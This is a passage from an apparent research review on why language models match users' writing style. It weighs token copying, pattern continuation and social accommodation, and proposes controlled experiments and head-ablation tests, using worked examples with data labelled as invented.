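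Status did affect the model's use of pronouns. When GPT-4.1 played the higher-status role, "we" and similar pronouns made up 3.7% of its words, compared with 2.9% in the lower-status role, and it used "I" and similar pronouns less. Leaders show the same pattern in studies of people. So a description of status can change a model's function words, but here the description covered the model's own role as well as its partner's.

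*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) kept the wording of the questions fixed and varied the description of the user. The researchers put a short biography before multiple-choice questions, changing the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They measured accuracy, counted refusals and looked for condescending language. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered less accurately for users with less education or weaker English. Copying from the question can't explain this difference, because every user asked the same questions. Pattern continuation might, since the biography is also part of the prompt and a model could continue the text in a way that suits the person described.

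But the study doesn't show whether models match some users' style more than others', because its questions came from standard tests and contained no personal style to match. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) likewise found that answers varied with the user's identity in all five applications it tested, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits, but it examined the content of the answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examines whether the penalty found with biographies also appears when only the user's dialect suggests who they are. This usefully separates stated identity from wording, but the penalty concerns the quality of answers, not their style.

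Kou and colleagues measured style matching and found a pattern that looks like sensitivity to status. Before the main experiment, they ranked varieties of English by social prestige, with British English at the top and African American English among the lowest. The OLMo-2 base model with 7 billion parameters already matched the more prestigious varieties more closely, with a correlation of 0.78. Accommodation theory predicts this, because people tend to converge towards speech of higher status. But the users' wording was the only sign of which variety they spoke. Kou and colleagues note that features of the less prestigious varieties are rare in training data, so the model may simply have been continuing the patterns that were more common there.

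Their retraining of a model on replies in the user's dialect also shows that a model's style can fail to follow the user's. In all four training runs with the most added examples, the model also began using dialect features in replies to people who had written in Standard English. It added between 0.1 and 1.06 such features per 100 words, while models trained on a control set added none. In replies to users of Singapore English, it sometimes used the features at more than nine times the user's own rate.

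Kou and colleagues then added examples that penalised using too much dialect, or using dialect with someone who hadn't used it. After training on these examples, a small OLMo model matched dialect users more closely, even on features absent from the examples, and its use of dialect with Standard English users did not detectably increase. Its matching now varied with the user, but the user's wording was still its only cue to which style to use.

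## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Users who write differently usually differ in other ways too, so differences in the replies they get could come from their wording or from their identity. Experiments can separate these by keeping the same passage in the context while changing its stated author, the reply's intended reader, or the information the prompt gives about that reader.

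These experiments have to cancel out the model's default style. Researchers can write each passage in two versions with the same content, one casual and one neutral, and compare the replies. If the replies contain 6 casual features per 100 words after the casual version and 2 after the neutral one, the difference of 4 is the passage's pull on the model's style. The designs below test whether that pull changes when the passage stays the same and only the person involved changes.

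### Changing the source of a passage

Suppose the context contains a casual 150-word passage about a broken boiler, followed by the neutral question "What should I check first?" Researchers can present the passage as the user's message, as a document the user pasted in, or as the model's earlier reply. They keep the wording, the question, and the distance between the passage and the new reply the same.

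Token copying predicts that the passage will influence the model's style equally in all three cases, because an induction head matches the current token to an earlier occurrence regardless of who wrote it. The simplest form of pattern continuation predicts the same. If the model also uses speaker labels to group turns, the passage should have the most influence when it appears as the model's own earlier reply. Accommodation predicts the most influence when the passage is the user's message. The comparison between the user's message and the pasted document is therefore the most informative.

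Formatting alone could produce a difference here, without any social purpose. Pasted documents often come with quotation marks or a heading, and a model may have learned in training that replies rarely match the style of quoted text. A better version of the experiment keeps the quotation marks in both conditions and changes only the sentence before them, from "Here is the note I wrote" to "Here is the note my landlord wrote".

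Blevins and colleagues ran part of this design by comparing each model's first reply with both speakers' earlier turns. But the two speakers had written different things, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the label. They also saw small rises in similarity to the opening turn on several measures, which is a reason to keep the passage's position fixed.

### Addressing one of two speakers

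In a group chat, Ana writes casually and Ben writes formally, and both ask how to reset the boiler. In the last line, researchers instruct the model to answer either Ana or Ben. Both messages are in the context every time, and they swap the speakers' styles and order across trials.

Token copying and pattern continuation predict the same mixture of styles in both replies, because the model has the same text to continue. Accommodation predicts a more casual reply to Ana than to Ben.

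Naming the person to answer in the last line could mislead researchers. If Ana's message begins with the label "Ana", an attention head that attends to earlier occurrences of that name may make her words more likely in the reply. The reply would then move towards Ana's style only because the instruction repeated her name. To check for this, researchers can add an instruction that mentions Ana but asks for a reply to someone else, such as "Answer Ben, using the details in Ana's message".

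People can track several speakers separately in one session. Wu and Cai cite a study in which speakers with different dialects took turns in random order, and listeners interpreted ambiguous words according to the dialect of whoever was speaking. The study tested understanding and did not test style matching. Researchers do not seem to have published a two-speaker experiment on style in language models.

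### Conveying a style without its words

A user can write a request in German, using either the formal "Könnten Sie mir bitte erklären" or the familiar "Kannst du mir mal erklären", and ask for the answer in English. Both phrases mean roughly "Can you explain to me". English uses "you" for both pronouns, so the reply can't copy the distinction. The replies to the two versions could still differ in contractions, greeting or sentence length.

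Token copying predicts no difference between the two English replies. Pattern continuation and accommodation both predict a more formal reply to the formal request, so this comparison tests only token copying. To separate the other two, researchers could use the same German message to request an explanation either for the user or for an English-speaking colleague. Pattern continuation predicts that the German wording will affect the reply's formality equally in both cases, whereas accommodation predicts a smaller effect when the colleague is the reader.

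Both languages share some tokens, including names, numerals, emoji and exclamation marks, so researchers have to keep these identical in the two versions. The versions also differ slightly in meaning, because the choice of pronoun reflects the relationship between the speakers. A model might respond to that information rather than to the register itself.

The priming experiments with no shared words, and those between Dutch and English, have already used part of this design, but they had no addressee to vary. In any of these experiments, researchers could also score only the parts of a reply that don't repeat the context, as Kou and colleagues did.

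### Describing a user without showing their style

An experiment could vary only a short note before the conversation, which describes the user as either a pharmacist or a twelve-year-old. The user then asks the same neutral question about a medicine. Token copying predicts that the replies will differ only in words that appear in the notes. Pattern continuation predicts no difference if the two notes have the same style. Accommodation predicts that each reply will suit the person described.

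Telling the model about the user's status is safer than telling it about their style, because a note that the user "writes in short, casual sentences" may act as an instruction to write that way. A strong effect would then be weak evidence of what the model does unprompted. Researchers could instead describe someone who writes in legal jargon but reads English poorly. A model that treats the description as an instruction should produce jargon, while one that accommodates the reader should write plainly.

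Describing the user's status, as in "The user is a pharmacist", can also give misleading results, because the word "pharmacist" makes technical language more likely wherever it appears. A control would apply the same description to somebody else, as in "The user's neighbour is a pharmacist". If both notes change the reply equally, the model is responding to the word rather than to who the user is.

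Accommodation makes a more specific prediction if researchers vary a user's knowledge and command of the language separately. Wu and Cai propose that a person's apparent competence combines how much they know with how reliably their words and meanings correspond. A pharmacist who is still learning English knows a lot but has less command of the language, so an accommodating reply should keep the technical terms and simplify the grammar. A reply to a native-speaking twelve-year-old should explain the technical terms but can use more complex sentences. A general tendency to write more simply for anyone described as less able would not produce this pattern.

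Studies of people have used descriptions in this way. In one that Wu and Cai discuss, participants read short biographies of two people who had moved from China. They were more lenient towards uninformative sentences only when the biography said the writer had a strong accent. In another, listeners stopped taking "the tall cup" to imply that there was a shorter one nearby after hearing that the speaker had an impairment affecting language. But that speaker also misnamed objects, and a later study found that such behaviour alone had a similar effect. If an experiment both describes a user and shows the user's behaviour, we can't tell which had the effect.

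The studies that put biographies before test questions ran part of this design for language models, but they did not measure style.

### Situations where matching would be unhelpful

In these experiments, the user's message stays the same but the purpose of the conversation changes. Suppose a user writes "Yesterday I goed to the market. What can I cook with an aubergine?" In one condition, an earlier line explains that the user is learning English and wants practice. In the other, it explains that the user is imitating their toddler as a joke.

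Token copying predicts that "goed" will become slightly more likely in both replies. Pattern continuation predicts that new errors, such as "eated", will also become more likely in both. Accommodation predicts that the reply to the learner will match the learner's short sentences but use correct verbs, while the reply to the joker might include some playful errors.

Accommodating a learner can look like copying. Wu and Cai cite evidence that people use full descriptions instead of pronouns more often with adult learners than with native speakers. A chatbot that did this might write "Slice the aubergine and fry the aubergine" instead of "Slice the aubergine and fry it". Token copying would also produce this repetition, but no more often for the learner than for the joker.

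Researchers could test hostility in the same way. "This is rubbish, fix it" could come from an angry customer or from someone who has explained that they and the chatbot always tease each other. Accommodation predicts a calmer reply to the customer. To rule out a calm default style, researchers would need to show that the model replies more calmly to the customer than to a neutral complaint, or that it replies differently to the customer and the person who is teasing.

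The explanation in the earlier line could also act as an instruction, since "we always tease each other" is close to a request for teasing. Kou and colleagues partly tested selective matching when they penalised unwanted dialect, but their models could rely on the user's wording, which this design keeps constant.

### Disabling attention heads

Researchers can also leave the conversation unchanged and disable parts of the model. They would use the same casual and neutral prompts throughout, disabling the token induction heads in one run, the concept induction heads in another, and randomly chosen heads in a third. They would score repeated words, spelling, sentence structure, length and formality separately.

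If token copying causes the matching, disabling token induction heads should reduce matching on every feature. If the model continues more abstract patterns by other means, disabling these heads should make it repeat fewer of the user's words but still match their sentence structure, length and register. Disabling concept induction heads should mainly affect whether the reply keeps the user's meanings. The accommodation explanation makes no definite prediction about any of these heads, because a model could accommodate by copying. A more useful test of accommodation is whether the model still responds differently to two addressees after the heads are disabled.

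*Reading Without a Reader* compared the best induction head in each model with 24 random heads, but a random head may be less important to the model in general. A fairer control would use random heads that, when disabled, raise the model's loss as much as disabling the induction head does. Şahin and colleagues could predict nearly a third of their training tokens by copying, so a rise in loss on ordinary text partly measures lost copying. Researchers should therefore match the heads by the rise in loss on tokens that copying can't predict.

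Disabling heads can also damage fluency. A damaged model might write shorter sentences or rely on common words, which would change its style scores for reasons unrelated to the user. Comparing replies to casual and neutral prompts under the same damage partly controls for this. Researchers should also explicitly ask the damaged model for a casual reply. If it can no longer write one, its failure to match a casual user doesn't help explain why it matched before.

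The number of disabled heads also matters. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 token heads for their paraphrasing examples because this was enough to disrupt exact copying without stopping the models from copying altogether. An experiment on style should therefore test a range, because results from a single number could be misleading.

The sets of heads also overlap. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the head that ranked highest for copying concepts also ranked highest for carrying information about the task. Disabling it might change a reply's style because the model loses that information. The distinction between token and concept heads was also weaker for single-token words. Most function words are single tokens, so token copying and concept copying may be hardest to tell apart in the words that style scores usually count.

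Other parts of the model can compensate for a missing head or help with copying, as the feed-forward blocks did in *Reading Without a Reader*. If style matching survives without the induction heads, it may still depend on copying by the remaining components.

The table summarises the six designs.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Token copying predicts | Pattern continuation predicts | Accommodation predicts | What could mislead |
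|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a passage | Its wording and position | Equal pull | Equal pull, or most from the model's own turn | Most pull from the user's message | Labels and quotation marks redirect attention |
| Which of two speakers the reply addresses | Both speakers' messages | Same style in both replies | Same style in both replies | Reply moves towards the addressee | A name leads the model to the text beside it |
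| Register of a request in another language | Content and language of the reply | No difference | Reply follows the register | Reply follows the register, mainly if the writer will read it | Shared symbols and small differences in meaning |
| Description of the user | The user's message | No difference | No difference | Reply suits the person described | The description acts as an instruction |
| Purpose of the conversation | The user's errors or insults | Equal repetition | Equal matching | Less matching where it would be unhelpful | Default style, or a hint that acts as an instruction |
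| Which heads are disabled | Prompts and scoring | All matching falls without token heads | Word reuse falls, but structure, length and register persist | No definite prediction | Loss of fluency, or copying by other components |

### A worked example

The two-speaker design can estimate how much matching comes from exposure to a style and how much more comes from replying to the person who used it. In this invented example, Ana's message is either casual or neutral, and Ben's is always neutral. The model replies to Ben, replies to Ben using the details in Ana's message, or replies to Ana. The measure is the number of casual features per 100 words of the reply.

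| Instruction (invented data) | Ana writes casually | Ana writes neutrally | Pull of Ana's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Ben | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Answer Ben, using Ana's details | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Answer Ana | 9.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

When the model answers Ben, Ana's casual style still adds 4.0 features per 100 words. This is the effect of exposure alone. When the model answers Ana, the pull is 6.5, so addressing her adds 2.5:

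$$(9.0-2.5)-(6.0-2.0)=2.5$$

Exposure therefore accounts for 4.0 of the 6.5, or about 62%, and the addressee for the other 38%. Comparing only the two replies to a casual Ana (9.0 and 6.0) would have put the addressee's effect at 3.0, which is too high because the model wrote slightly more casually to Ana even when her message was neutral.

When the instruction mentions Ana without addressing her, her style has a pull of 5.0, so directing the model to her message accounts for 1.0 of the added 2.5. The remaining 1.5, about 23% of the total, is the best estimate of what addressing Ana contributes. The estimate is rough because "using Ana's details" might direct the model to her message more or less strongly than "Answer Ana" does.

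Detecting an effect of this size takes a lot of data, because the estimate combines the random variation in four averages. Suppose individual replies have a standard deviation of 4 features per 100 words. With 100 independent replies in each cell, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6, so an estimate of 1.5 could easily be due to chance. With 400 replies in each cell, the margin falls to about 0.8. The replies should come from many different scenarios, because 400 answers about one boiler would be weak evidence of how the model writes about other subjects.

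The result also depends on the scale. As a ratio, Ana's casual style makes the reply 3.5 times as casual when the model uses her details (7.0 divided by 2.0) and 3.6 times as casual when it answers her (9.0 divided by 2.5), so addressing Ana adds almost nothing to the effect. Researchers therefore need to choose the scale before they see the results, and a finding that holds on both scales is much more convincing.

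A positive result would show that a style's influence on the model depends on whom the model is addressing. It would support accommodation only if researchers had specified in advance what purpose the change in style would serve.

### Models that make copying easier to isolate

Removing heads from a finished model is a blunt method, and two newer kinds of model offer an alternative. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, released in October 2026, have a separate component for copying. At each step, the ordinary part of the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The copying component assigns probabilities only to tokens already in the context, by pointing to the positions where they occur. The model combines the two:

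$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(v)+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here *v* is a possible next token and λ is the weight on copying. The model recomputes λ at each step and can lower it when nothing in the context is worth copying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary part gives "lol" a probability of 0.02, the copying component gives it 0.20, and λ is 0.3. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.074, and about 81% of it comes from the copying component. Researchers can make this calculation for every token in a reply.

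In the two-speaker experiment, researchers could also check whether the copying component gives more weight to Ana's message when the model answers Ana. They could then set λ to zero and measure how much her style still influences the reply. If casual spelling disappeared but short sentences remained, the copying component would explain only the spelling.

Setting λ to zero would not remove all copying, because the ordinary part of these models contains a few induction heads and can still copy. That part was also trained with the copying component and never had to predict every repeated token without it, so removing the component may damage the text in much the same way as disabling heads.

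Researchers can also overestimate the copying component's effect. About 60% of the tokens in the models' training text had already appeared within the same stretch of up to 4,000 tokens, so the copying component may produce a word such as "the" that the model would have written anyway. Comparing casual and neutral versions of the same message would help correct for this.

The models have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and each can be compared fairly with an ordinary counterpart that had the same training. They are far smaller than the models behind most commercial chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned the largest ones on example replies, which makes simple tests with a user possible. The models would need further training to test whether training on human preferences changes how copying depends on the addressee. The researchers evaluated the models mainly on text prediction,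 reasoning, code and retrieval, so studying style matching would be a new use for them.

The other option is to test a model whose training rewarded copying less. Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with copyable tokens excluded from the loss, and researchers could give it and its ordinary counterpart the same prompts. If both matched a user's sentence structure equally well, that kind of matching would not require strong token copying.

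A lower score for the altered model would be harder to interpret, because that model was worse at predicting text in general. After 5,000 training steps, its loss on new text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for a model that had skipped the same number of random tokens. Its training also skipped repeats of common pairs such as "of the", which could directly affect its use of function words.

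The altered model may also have learned to avoid repetition. After "of the" had appeared once, a second "of the" did not count towards the loss, but "of" followed by a new word did. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads that attended most strongly to the position a copying head would use. In the altered model, six of them made the correct repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A low matching score could therefore mean that the model avoids the user's words, not just that it doesn't copy them.

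### Combining the tests

No single experiment can decide between the explanations, because each design has a flaw that can produce or hide the predicted result. Speaker labels can direct a model to one person's text without any social purpose, descriptions can act as instructions, and disabling attention heads can make a model write badly. Because these flaws differ, agreement among several designs is more informative than a large effect in one.

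Suppose a model writes more casually to Ana than to Ben, even after researchers control for mentioning her name. Suppose also that describing a user's status changes the reply in the predicted direction, but giving the same description of a neighbour does not. The first result could occur because the name leads the model to nearby text, but this would not explain the second, because the described user's message is neutral. Token copying and a strict form of pattern continuation would have trouble explaining both results.

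If the difference between Ana and Ben disappeared once the instruction mentioned both, and descriptions had no effect, there would be little reason to think the model was adjusting to its reader. Before accepting that result, researchers would need to check that the model could identify the reader, for example by asking it afterwards. They would also need to show that their measures could detect a change in style when the prompt explicitly asked for one.

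The right explanation may differ between features of style. A model might copy a user's nouns regardless of who the reader is, match their sentence length by continuing the pattern in the text, and adjust its technical vocabulary to suit a reader who has been described to it. An average over all three features would hide these differences, so researchers should report each one separately.

A base model can learn to vary its style by addressee just from predicting text, so even consistent results would leave it unclear whether this variation came from pretraining or later training. Running the same experiments on the base model and after each later stage of training would show when the variation appears. If it grew during preference training while the effect of exposure shrank, that would be evidence that preference training had favoured adjusting to the reader and not just matching style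 in general.
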